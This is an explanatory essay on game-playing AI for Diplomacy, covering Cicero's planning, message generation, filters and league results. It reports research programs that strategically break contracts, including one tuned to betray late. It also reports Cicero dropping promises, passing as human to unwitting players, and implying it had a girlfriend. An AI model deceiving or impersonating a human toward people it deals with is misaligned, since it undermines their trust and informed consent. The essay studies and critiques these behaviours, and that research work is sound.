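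BRBot had a good model of people and did nearly as well as Diplodocus without the more elaborate training, which makes it harder to say which part of the method mattered. The gap between them in this tournament could be due to chance, though Diplodocus was well ahead of BRBot in a much larger set of games among programs. The results also don't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The contractor who ran the games mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

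Three expert players then reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", and cited a game in which it kept leaving itself open to a Russian attack. But the experts also complained of bad openings and plain blunders, so unfamiliar conventions may not fully explain its trouble.

All three experts chose one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest. Two called Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, but the third called it very weak. One expert described Diplodocus-High as practical, boring and uninterested in cooperation. This expert said that many great no-press players are like that, but that the style "will not hold up in press games".

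### Contracts, and programs that broke them

On 6 December 2022, two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, DeepMind published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let DeepMind's no-press programs from 2020, which could not talk, make deals by offering each other formal contracts about the coming turn.

They tried two sets of rules. Under the first, any two players could agree to peace by both proposing it, which barred each from attacking the other's units or supply centres and from helping anyone else to do so. Under the second, a player could offer each rival a contract that fixed every order both would give that turn. Each player then chose one contract from those it had made or received, and a contract took effect only if both sides chose it. A greedy offer was likely to fail because the other player would probably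 have a better one to choose.

The programs valued a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. They chose among possible deals using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two players expect with the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they expect without it. A deal that gains each player 4 points scores 16, while one that gains one player 7 and the other 1 scores 7, although the total gain is 8 in both cases.

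At first the programs had to keep their contracts. In 10,000 games for each mix of players, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical programs that could not. When the only deal they could make was peace, they won up to 56% more often. This supports the view that the negotiating programs in the 2017 and 2018 contests failed because they chose their deals badly.

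Kramár and colleagues next let some programs break their contracts, as players can in the real game. The simplest ones signed deals and then moved as if they had not. A more sophisticated kind looked for the move that would best exploit a partner who kept the deal. In the earlier example, it would agree to support Austria's attack on Munich and then consider moving to Vienna instead if Austria's move left it empty. These programs won two to three times as often as the honest ones.

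The researchers tried two defences. Some programs refused to deal for the rest of the game with any player that had broken a contract with them, which reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes removed it. Others punished a cheat by choosing moves that maximised their own expected result minus the cheat's. When most players in a game were punishers, the cheats won less often than the punishers did.

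A cheat could adapt to this by waiting, so the team built one that kept its contracts until a betrayal would bring a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. After the team tuned both thresholds for games against six punishers, the program kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. In games where it cheated, it first did so around turn 82 of 101 on average under the peace rules, and it won 53% of those games. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers, and 1.0% more often when contracts fixed exact orders. The researchers noted that people also sometimes keep their word until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

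The threat of punishment made honesty the better strategy nearly all the time, but the researchers had built the punishers to punish even when it hurt their own position. A program free to learn might stop punishing, since revenge uses up moves that could win centres. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggested in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that repeated games or a reputation system might be needed to sustain cooperation.

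The contracts also made cheating easy to identify, because each one stated exactly which moves it allowed and everyone saw the orders afterwards. A promise like "I'll help you in the south if I can" is much harder to check. No people took part in these experiments, and no program had to persuade anyone that it would keep its word.

### What an observer could have known in mid-2022

Someone following the subject in mid-2022 would have known about SearchBot, DORA and piKL, but not Diplodocus or the contracts. They could have concluded that moving the pieces well was no longer the main obstacle. DORA's results also suggested that developers would need records of human games, preferably with the messages.

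Programs went from "far weaker" than people to the top 2% of a popular site in one summer, which might have made an observer doubt the long forecasts of the period. But the jump came from adding search to imitation, and it was not obvious what a search over possible conversations would look like. Gray and colleagues left open whether their methods would extend to games in which players can communicate.

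The hardest thing to judge was how far good tactics could make up for poor negotiation. Goff raised this when he reviewed a game in which SearchBot's neighbours had crushed it in the opening years. He wrote that whom the others attack first is a matter of chance when players can't send messages, but that a player has a good deal of control over it when they can. He wondered whether SearchBot would survive long enough in a game with messages for its tactics to matter.

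The no-press results could not settle this, because the human players in those games could not discuss which neighbour to attack or tell each other about a player who seemed odd. If players could exchange messages, a program would face opponents who coordinated far better than SearchBot's had, and it would have to persuade them to let it into their alliances.

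## How Cicero planned moves and wrote messages

Cicero had to find good moves and persuade other players to help with them. Its designers kept the method that had worked in no-press Diplomacy, a search for strong moves that stays close to human habits, and used the results to steer a language model. Bakhtin and colleagues linked the search to the language model through an "intent", which consisted of the orders Cicero planned for itself and the orders it wanted from the player it was writing to. The language model only had to write messages that fitted this intent, without working out what would be good for a country such as Austria.

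### One turn, from the board to the orders

The Cicero paper's diagram of the system shows an exchange in which Cicero plays Austria. Cicero has asked Italy to support an Austrian army from Vienna into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return.

Cicero first uses a model trained on human games to predict what every player is likely to do, based on the board, the recent orders and its conversations. A planning algorithm then revises the predictions, giving more weight to orders that would benefit the player who gives them. Next, Cicero chooses the orders that do best for Austria against the revised predictions. Suppose these include the move to Bohemia and an order for the Austrian army in Serbia to help Italy into Bulgaria.

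Cicero also looks for orders that would help Austria and that Italy might plausibly agree to, such as support from Tyrolia for the move to Bohemia. Austria's orders and Italy's together make up the intent. The language model writes several possible replies to fit this intent, and filters reject those that make no sense, conflict with the plan or reveal too much. The diagram's example of a suitable reply is "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL" (Serbia, Greece and Bulgaria).

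Cicero repeats all this whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders it planned last. It may therefore tell Italy accurately what orders it plans to submit and then change them after a message from Turkey.

Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write each message, which is slow when a turn lasts five minutes and six other people are writing. According to the paper's supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to keep the orders up to date. A new message from Italy interrupted work on a reply to Italy, but a message from Turkey did not. If every message had interrupted every reply, Cicero might never have answered anyone during a busy turn. However, this meant a reply to Italy could ignore something Turkey had just revealed.

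The team also trained a model on human games to predict when to write, but most people in those games wrote too little. The top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average. The team therefore added some rules. During the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to everyone at the start of each turn. At any stage, it tried to contact a player if its first plan for the turn had the two of them helping each other or attacking the same opponent.

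### Predicting the other players

The website webDiplomacy supplied records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included the players' messages, about 12.9 million in all. The team used the records to train Cicero's anchor policy, which predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations that one player could see.

A policy that only imitates human players is easy to fool once it takes messages into account. Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" People normally write this only after an agreement, so an imitation policy might move the unit even if nobody had agreed to anything and the move was a blunder.

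The team showed the same weakness in a position where the imitation policy predicted a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. When Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, the policy predicted an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. It had learned that thanks and agreed moves occur together, but not that the agreement causes both.

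Cicero corrected such predictions with piKL, a method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to do what people usually do in the same position. For player *i*, it looks for the policy *π*ᵢ with the largest value of

*U*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) − *λ* *D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ).

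Here *π*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else, *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score and *τ*ᵢ is the anchor policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

*D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ) = Σ *π*ᵢ(*a*) ln(*π*ᵢ(*a*) / *τ*ᵢ(*a*)), summed over the possible actions *a*.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as *π*ᵢ puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. *λ* sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits. When *λ* is large, the predicted player acts much like the anchor policy, and when it is close to zero, the player acts almost entirely to maximize the score.

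Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL works in rounds. In round *t*, it first calculates *Q*ᵢ(*a*), the expected score from action *a* if the others follow their current predicted policies. It then gives each action a probability proportional to

*τ*ᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*ᵢ(*a*) / *λ*).

Finally, it averages this result, *π*ᵢ′, with those of the earlier rounds:

new *π*ᵢ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × old *π*ᵢ + (1/*t*) × *π*ᵢ′.

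Jacob and colleagues proved that their version of this procedure converges to an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching policies once the penalty for unusual behaviour is included.

### A promise worth breaking

Suppose Italy has promised to support Austria's attack on Munich but could attack Vienna instead. The numbers in this table are invented, and each value is Italy's expected share of the final score. The values stay fixed here, but in a real calculation they would change with the predictions for the other players.

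| Italy's action | Anchor probability | Value | Probability at *λ* = 0.1 | Probability at *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.8 | 0.10 | 69% | 1% |
| Attack Vienna | 0.2 | 0.16 | 31% | 99% |

At *λ* = 0.1, keeping the promise has a weight of 0.8 × *e*¹ = 2.17, and attacking has a weight of 0.2 × *e*¹·⁶ = 0.99. Dividing each by their total of 3.17 gives 69% and 31%. Italy would gain from the attack, but not enough to outweigh the habit of keeping such promises.

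At *λ* = 0.01 the exponents are 10 and 16. The attack's higher value now multiplies its odds by *e*⁶, or about 400, which far outweighs the anchor policy's four-to-one odds in favour of the promise, so Italy almost certainly attacks.

Jacob and colleagues measured the effect of *λ* in no-press Diplomacy. With *λ* = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With *λ* = 0.001, which pulled it only slightly towards human play, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human orders. DORA, which had learned entirely from its own games, predicted only 29.1% of human orders for individual units.

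Cicero modelled players as a mixture of types, each with its own *λ*, as Bakhtin and colleagues had done in Diplodocus. It used six values of *λ* between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In the invented example, averaging over all six gives Italy about a 30% chance of keeping its promise.

The team adjusted these values to the position. Cicero used larger values when the likely outcomes varied widely, because people seemed to pay less attention to small differences in such positions. On the first turn, it multiplied all the values by ten so that it would expect and play the variety of openings that people choose.

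### Handling lies without a lie detector

During play, Cicero had no component that judged whether a message was a lie. A promise changed the anchor policy, because people who promise a move usually make it. The planning algorithm then accounted for whether the player would benefit from a different move. The more a player stood to lose by keeping a promise, the less the promise affected Cicero's predictions.

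Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would do better to stop. Cicero proposes ending the fight. The team compared Cicero's plans after three possible replies from England.

In the first case, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France, played by Cicero, withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will move back to the North Sea. Cicero withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

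In the second, England answers that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third, England again offers to leave the Channel, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Moving them would leave France too exposed, so Cicero rejects the demand when planning its moves. It still withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast. Cicero does not need to decide whether England is lying, because accepting the demand would be bad for France either way.

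This works best against promises that the other player has an obvious reason to break, or requests that would plainly hurt Cicero. It protects less well against plausible lies. If England would normally gain by withdrawing from the Channel but has a less obvious reason to stay, a false promise to withdraw will fit Cicero's estimate of England's interests. The defence therefore depends on how well Cicero values positions.

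Privacy made the predictions harder. If Austria and Italy are secretly planning to attack Munich, Germany can't be expected to defend against the plan. Cicero therefore ran piKL separately for each of the other six players, each time using only its own conversation with that player.

But the other players also had private conversations that Cicero couldn't see. For example, Germany might have agreed to support France into either Munich or the Ruhr. If Cicero predicted each player's orders separately, it could easily predict that Germany would support one move and France would make the other. To reduce such mismatches, Cicero sampled 1,000 combinations of the six players' orders and gave more weight to combinations whose orders tended to occur together.

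### Choosing its own orders

Once it had predictions for the others, Cicero chose the action *a* with the largest value of

*u*ᵢ(*a*, *π*₋ᵢ) + *λ* ln *τ*ᵢ(*a*), with *λ* = 0.003.

The first term is the expected score, and the second favours orders a person would likely give after the same conversation. As in Diplodocus, the second term only weakly influenced the program's own moves.

If Cicero plays Italy in the invented example, keeping the promise scores 0.10 + 0.003 × ln 0.8, or about 0.099. Attacking Vienna scores 0.16 + 0.003 × ln 0.2, or about 0.155, so Cicero attacks. The anchor policy favors the promise four to one, but this gives it an advantage of only 0.004, which can change the choice only when the two actions are almost equally good. The final choice of orders included no other reward for keeping a promise, though this does not show how often Cicero misled people in practice.

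The team trained the network that produced the values much as it had trained Diplodocus, through self-play kept close to human behaviour. But players of the full game coordinate by talking, and simulating their conversations would have required far too much computing power.

The team avoided simulating the players' discussions by training a model to predict all seven players' orders together. In human games, German support for a French move tends to come on the same turn as the move, because the players have discussed it. The model can reproduce this pattern without access to the discussion. The team used it as the anchor during self-play.

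To test the result, Bakhtin and colleagues played one Cicero against six copies of a program that imitated human orders and messages. Cicero scored 32.0% on average. When the team replaced Cicero's value network with one trained only on human games, the score fell to 25.8%, so self-play had helped against these opponents. However, the imitation programs were much easier to beat than good human players, and a single copy scored only 4.5% against six Ciceros.

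### Turning a plan into a message

Cicero's part of the intent was the set of orders it planned to submit. The team chose this partly to make Cicero as honest as possible about the current turn, and partly because an ally can only help with a plan it knows. It also meant that Cicero might tell an enemy where it was about to attack.

To choose the recipient's half, Cicero used two sets of predictions. One came from piKL and reflected both what would be good for the recipient and what people usually do. The other came from a model of the moves people would be likely to discuss at that point in the conversation. Cicero considered only actions that were at least a tenth as likely as the top choice in both sets, and picked the one that was best for itself. It could therefore propose a better move than the recipient had in mind, but wouldn't normally ask for something absurd.

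The language model that wrote Cicero's messages had 2.7 billion parameters. The team started with R2C2, a general model trained on internet text, and trained it further on the messages in webDiplomacy's records. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders, the time since the last message and the sender's skill rating on a scale of one to five. During play, the team always set the rating to five so that Cicero would write like a strong player.

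The first message of a game was a weak point because there was no earlier conversation to set the style. Diplomacy experts wrote good opening messages for the team, which put two of them into the model's input as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages generated with these examples 73% of the time.

### Labelling 12.9 million messages

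To learn to write messages that fitted an intent, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents. The records of human games contained messages and final orders, but not what each sender meant to propose.

The simplest label would have been the orders that the two players later submitted, but those orders are misleading if a player lied, or was sincere but changed plans later in the turn. Suppose Italy promises to support the attack on Munich and then attacks Vienna. The label would pair a promise of help with an attack on the player who received it. From enough such examples, the model could learn that a player who plans to attack Vienna should promise support into Munich.

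Instead, the team trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels. They trained it only on exchanges they judged truthful, so that it would learn what a message proposes when the sender means it. Italy's false promise would get the label "support Austria into Munich", whatever Italy went on to do.

No one had marked the lies in the records, so the team estimated where they were. They used an early dialogue model to calculate the probability that a player would begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". A complaint is more likely when someone's orders don't match what they promised. The team discarded the 5% of turns most likely to draw such a complaint, and used this method only to prepare the training data.

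To deal with changes of plan, Cicero's developers showed the labelling model nothing that came after the message it was labelling. They also added a line from each player to the end of the conversation saying "I've entered those orders," so that the model would assume the two had just agreed.

The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched to orders by hand. The first version of the model included the right orders in 77% of its predictions. This rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations, and to 93% when they added the lines of agreement. Removing the suspected lies brought it to 97%. The last improvement was about eight messages in this small test, but a few bad labels per hundred would have meant hundreds of thousands in the full dataset.

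The resulting language model could write quite different messages in the same position, depending on Cicero's intent. In one example, Cicero plays England and asks France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" when it intends to land an army in Belgium with French help. If it intends to help France take Belgium, it offers support instead.

### What the experts thought of the messages

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations. The first version received only the conversation, the second also received the board position and other facts about the game, and the third, which Cicero used, received the intent as well.

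| What the model saw | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Showing the model the board made 28 more of the 126 messages consistent with the board, and adding the intent corrected only four more. The intent had a larger effect on consistency with the plan, raising the number of acceptable messages from 105 to 117.

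The full model wrote messages consistent with the plan 93% of the time, but a model that couldn't see the plan still did so 83% of the time. Many messages in Diplomacy, such as a greeting or a question about Germany, would presumably fit almost any plan. The 93% figure therefore somewhat overstates the full model's control over the content.

"High quality" meant notably good by the standard of an average human player, and even the full model reached this in little more than a third of cases. It beat the second version by ten messages, which could be partly luck. Both experts co-wrote the paper, but they didn't know which version had written each message, which makes favouritism less likely. They had chosen the situations for being interesting, so the ratings are better evidence of the differences between the versions than of how well Cicero wrote in a typical exchange.

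### Filtering out bad messages

Cicero's language model often wrote nonsense. It referred to moves that had never happened, proposed impossible ones and miscounted armies. One bad message could lose Cicero an ally, and it could also lead to more bad messages, because the model tended to continue in the style of the conversation so far.

Cicero's main defence against nonsense messages was a set of 16 classifiers, programs trained to tell real human messages from flawed ones. The team produced the flawed messages automatically, for example by swapping one place name for another, or by hiding half of a message and having a weaker model guess the missing words. They also made sets of messages with mistakes about numbers, negations and reasons, because the language model was bad at all of these. Cicero rejected a message if any one classifier was confident enough that it was nonsense.

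In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of those that experts had called nonsense. They did this by being very strict. On the larger set that the team used to tune them, they rejected 63% of messages, while experts had marked only 24% as nonsense, so most of the rejected messages must have made sense. These rejections were acceptable because Cicero could always write another message, although each attempt took time. The median message length also fell by 7.3%.

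A second filter checked whether a message fitted the intent. It estimated how likely Cicero's planned orders would seem before and after the message, and rejected the message if they became clearly less likely. In a test set of 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, only 20 contradicted their intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 for every contradiction it caught. An expert who looked through rejected messages from five other games agreed that most were not clear contradictions, but thought the conversation was better without them.

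The third filter dealt with messages that gave away too much. Cicero wrote eight candidates and ran piKL again for each, to predict how the recipient would respond and how that would affect the value of Cicero's planned orders. If the best and worst candidates differed enough, it rejected the bottom three and chose at random from the other five. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected by chance.

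Simpler rules removed repeated messages, strings of very short messages and offensive language. They also blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", that tended to lead Cicero to invent a personal life or discuss problems with the website.

These simple rules rejected 15.5% of a sample of 1,330 messages from the league games. In the league, the nonsense classifiers rejected 53% of messages, and the check against the intent rejected 19%. The believer in scaling who argued on LessWrong that Cicero's filters did little cited only the 15.5% figure, which greatly understates how much the system relied on filtering.

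Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

### What the design left out

Cicero modeled its messages only in terms of the orders players would give on the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that it did not account for how they might affect its relationships later in the game.

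Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and orders its army in Tyrolia to hold instead of supporting Austria's attack on Munich. Austria will be angrier if Cicero had promised the support than if it had refused. But the board and the orders are the same in both cases, and Cicero's value network had no other input, so Cicero would not account for Austria's lost trust when planning the turn. It could respond to Austria's anger on the next turn, when Austria's complaint changed its predictions, but it would already have broken the promise.

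According to the paper, Cicero did not plan its conversations around winning a player's favour over several turns, although its value network could recognise positions that tended to lead to useful cooperation. In its publicity, however, Meta AI wrote that Cicero could work out that it would need a certain player's support later in the game and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor".

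Each of Cicero's intents included moves for the current turn and the next, which gave the language model something sensible to write about the future. Cicero chose the current turn's moves by comparing their value, but filled in the later ones by predicting what people would usually do. Jonathan Gratch, a negotiation researcher quoted in the article that USC ICT reprinted, was therefore right in a limited sense when he praised Cicero for grounding its messages in "multistep planning".

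Cicero could still discuss longer plans, because the people it had learned from routinely did so. Meta AI's project page, *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, shows it encouraging Italy to try a "lepanto", a well-known attack on Turkey by sea that takes several turns. Cicero's reason, that Turkey has committed its forces against Russia, is sensible. A model that had learned from thousands of similar conversations could give this advice without any long-range planning, though a reader could easily take it as evidence of such planning.

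The intents also specified only who would move where. They could not specify that Cicero should ask a question to test someone's loyalty, reveal a secret at a useful moment or explain a past decision. Cicero sometimes did these things by imitation, but the planner did not choose them for a purpose. The team considered intents that would set a message's tone or describe a third player's moves, but decided against them because they would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

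Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out another drawback of the design in their essay on Cicero, which Communications of the ACM republished. A program that learns chess or Go entirely through self-play can adapt to a new board by playing itself again. Cicero depended on how people talk about one map, so Marcus and Davis thought that for a different map, people would have to play another 125,000 games on it and Cicero would have to be retrained almost from scratch.

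## Cicero's forty blitz games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of a blitz league on webDiplomacy. Cicero played against six people in each game, and 82 different people took part. Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. It sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play, an average of about 132 per game, and games averaged a little under two hours.

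*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the league's rules. If nobody had won outright by the end of 1908, the eighth game year, the game stopped and sum-of-squares scoring divided the points. Players could talk before the Spring and Fall orders but not while retreating or adding units, so a full game had 16 negotiation turns of five minutes each. Cicero's 132 messages come to about eight per negotiation turn over a full game.

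### What forty games can establish

Bakhtin and colleagues emphasised that Cicero's score of 25.8% was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, since the other six players share the rest. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an equal one-seventh share.

The supplement lists every player's average score in games with Cicero. Of the 82 people, 37 played just one game. The 18 who played five or more filled 129 of the 240 human seats and averaged 14.4%, while everyone else averaged 10.0%. Cicero's average was still about 1.8 times that of the 18 frequent players.

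Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a margin of error for the 25.8%, but other results allow a rough estimate. When Cicero played 280 simulated games against imitation programs, its average had a standard error of 1.7 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of games, so for 40 games the figure would be

1.7 × √(280/40) ≈ 4.5 points.

The standard error of four points for Diplodocus, over 50 no-press games against people, implies almost the same figure.

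On this estimate, Cicero finished about two and a half standard errors above the equal share. An average player would do that well by luck roughly once in a hundred such series. So Cicero was very probably better than the average participant, but how much better is much less clear. Its long-run average against these people could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 35%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the same people appeared in many of the games and 40 games can't be divided equally among seven countries.

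### Three rankings

Bakhtin and colleagues placed Cicero in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played five or more. The supplement's list shows how much Cicero's rank depends on the minimum number of games. The table counts Cicero as a player.

| Minimum games played | Players who qualify | Cicero's place | Place as a share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
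| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 11% |

The cut-off makes little difference, and there was a good reason for it, since one game of Diplomacy is very little evidence of a player's skill. Six of the nine people ahead of Cicero, including all of the top five, had played only one game. Thirteen others who played once scored nothing.

The only regular with a better average than Cicero scored 35.1% over 11 games. Over so few games, the average has a standard error of eight or nine points, about the size of the player's lead over Cicero. The best of 18 averages is also likely to be partly luck. If the lead was real, Cicero and this player would each have needed nearly 80 games for it to reach two standard errors. The next regular below Cicero averaged 24.5% over six games and could easily have been better than Cicero too.

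The list slightly favours Cicero because it includes only games in which Cicero played. Every person on it faced Cicero in every game, while Cicero never faced itself. This probably lowered people's scores by about two percentage points on average, from 14.3% to 12.4%.

Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament held as part of the league. Each participant could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. That rule favours people who play more games. A player who scored 50%, 40%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0% would average 22% over all six games but receive a tournament score of 40%. Someone who played only three games would have to count all of them, and only six participants played five or more. Winning was still an achievement, but it adds little to the evidence from the 40 games about Cicero's strength.

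### What "human-level" means

The Cicero paper has "human-level play" in its title and claims "strong human-level performance" in its discussion. That is a fair description for this league, where Cicero scored well above the average and was among the better participants.

The league did not show that Cicero was superhuman or could beat the best human players. Meta's heading for its account of the league, "CICERO plays, and wins", is true of the tournament but could be read as a broader claim.

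The strength of Cicero's opponents is hard to judge. When Meta's developers took questions on Reddit after the announcement, they described a mixture of new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. Specialist-Regret241, a user who had played in the league, also saw a wide range of skill but thought that nobody there ranked at the top of the game. The same user later recalled some "pretty good" participants who had been involved in playtesting and design.

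Meta had access to stronger opposition. Andrew Goff and Noam Brown, who both worked on Cicero, came second and third at the 2022 North American championship (Hood, 2022, *Tanya Gill Takes Dipcon*). A long series of games against six players of that standard would have been a much harder test.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh stressed in The Conversation that Cicero was not superhuman, but one of his reasons was mistaken. He wrote that around 10% of the people it played had beaten it. Cicero's top-10% placing was based on players' average scores, and many more people must have finished ahead of it in individual games. Specialist-Regret241, a self-described "generally crap player", reported finishing ahead of it in two of three games.

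Walsh also contrasted Cicero with Go programs, which he said would now beat the human world champion 100–0. No Diplomacy player could have a record like that against competent opponents, because six people can always unite against one. Even a superhuman program would lose many games. It would show its superiority by averaging a higher score than the best people did against the same opponents, which Cicero never had the chance to do.

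Walsh expected Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, who came fourth in the 2006 world championship, to beat Cicero easily. That was a guess, since Walsh had no games between them to go on. He made it partly because he believed Cicero always kept its deals, which people could exploit if they knew. In fact, Cicero dropped agreements when its plans changed. Walsh could still be right about Hassabis, particularly in a slower game.

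### Help from the format

Several critics thought blitz suited a computer. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in Communications of the ACM, presumed that blitz involved less negotiation than the full game, and said that people might still dominate if they had longer to talk. Walsh thought Cicero had an unfair advantage because it could easily keep up six conversations at once.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most detailed version of this criticism in *On the Diplomacy AI*. He argued that five minutes is very little time for a person to think, plan and talk, but "an eternity" for a computer. People also tend to write less to a player they are about to attack, and experienced opponents treat sudden silence as a warning. Cicero, however, could keep sending everyone long, friendly explanations.

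The time limit probably favoured Cicero overall, though nobody measured by how much. Cicero could write to all six other players at once, while a person has to type one message after another. But Mowshowitz was wrong that Cicero hardly suffered from the time pressure, since it wrote slowly and its designers had to take shortcuts to keep up.

The fast pace of blitz games may also have hidden Cicero's mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the errors that got past Cicero's filters didn't reveal that it was an AI because the players were in a hurry and people occasionally make similar errors.

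The fixed ending rewarded attacks on the final turn, because the victim could not retaliate. In the earlier scoring example, where the four survivors have 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the player in second place has 30.9% of the points. Taking one centre from the leader on the final turn would raise that to 37.6%. Mowshowitz thought people were slow to plan for the ending because they are used to longer games, whereas Cicero took account of the end date throughout.

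One of Cicero's developers replied that the early finish had probably hurt Cicero because it was good at endgames. The developer also pointed out that strong players thought highly of its tactics, and that Diplodocus had come first in a no-press tournament without a fixed end date. This is decent evidence that Cicero's tactics did not depend on the league's rules, but it doesn't show how well Cicero negotiated.

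The format was also new. Markus Zijlstra, a co-author of the Cicero paper, was closely involved in organising the league. He had been promoting "Blitz Press", with its five-minute turns, as the newest way to play, according to NADF's hobby news page *Fogel Tops Virtual Diplomacy League*. Even good Diplomacy players can't have had much practice at it, so the league was a poor guide to how well people might play blitz with more practice.

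### Playing without a name

The website hid usernames during games, so players couldn't tell whether they had played against the same account before. Most regulars therefore faced Cicero many times without being able to study it.

Mowshowitz argued that Cicero had a weakness that stayed hidden because opponents took it for a human. People hesitate to betray an ally partly because the victim may spend the rest of the game on revenge. Cicero usually didn't retaliate, since revenge rarely improves a player's own position. If Italy knows that Austria won't retaliate, it can attack Vienna whenever the move looks profitable, but if it thinks Austria is an ordinary person, it has to allow for revenge. In the league, Cicero benefited from that caution without having to spend units on punishing anyone.

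He had seen what could happen otherwise in a recorded game between one person and six copies of Cicero. The person playing Russia got into serious trouble early but recovered once he started asking what a bot would do in each situation. He attacked when it suited him and stopped worrying about annoying his neighbours. It was only one game, and Russia had some luck, but it shows how knowing about Cicero could change a person's play.

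None of the messages in the 40 games suggested that anyone believed they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player mentioned in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had passed as a human player.

Cicero passed as human in the sense that nobody exposed it. This is an easier standard than a test in which judges know a machine may be present and have to identify it. Meta did not ask the players during the games whether they suspected anything, and someone with five minutes and six conversations to manage had little reason to raise the subject, so we can't tell how many had private doubts.

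### What Meta told the players

The webDiplomacy site tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI players. But Meta did not tell the league's players that any of their games included an AI.

Brown and colleagues said they did not warn players about Cicero because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and because they thought disclosure would make the comparison unfair. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players had said they tried to find the program so they could attack it, though they often failed.

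The second reason is sound if the aim is to compare Cicero with a person in the same seat. If the six other players agreed to eliminate the bot, the game would reveal little about its ability to negotiate. But in any real use, people may well know or guess that they are dealing with a program, and the league did not show how Cicero would do then.

After the experiment, Meta told all the participants about Cicero, offered them a way to contact the researchers, and asked for permission before publishing their conversations. Participants could refuse publication, but they had already negotiated with a machine that they took for a person, and a general notice on a website is a weak substitute for asking for their consent beforehand.

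Cicero sometimes made the pretence more explicit. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, cites a message in which Cicero implied to a human player that it had a girlfriend. The survey warns that such a lie could win trust by making Cicero seem human. Cicero's planner handled only military orders, so it could not have chosen the lie for that purpose, but the message would still have misled the person reading it.

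### Slower games

Meta originally planned to test Cicero in games with a day for each turn. In a Reddit exchange with AnArgumentativeFool, a developer explained that one such game can last for months, so the team switched to five-minute turns to collect enough results. The blitz format may have helped Cicero, but the need to finish more games is enough to explain why Meta chose it.

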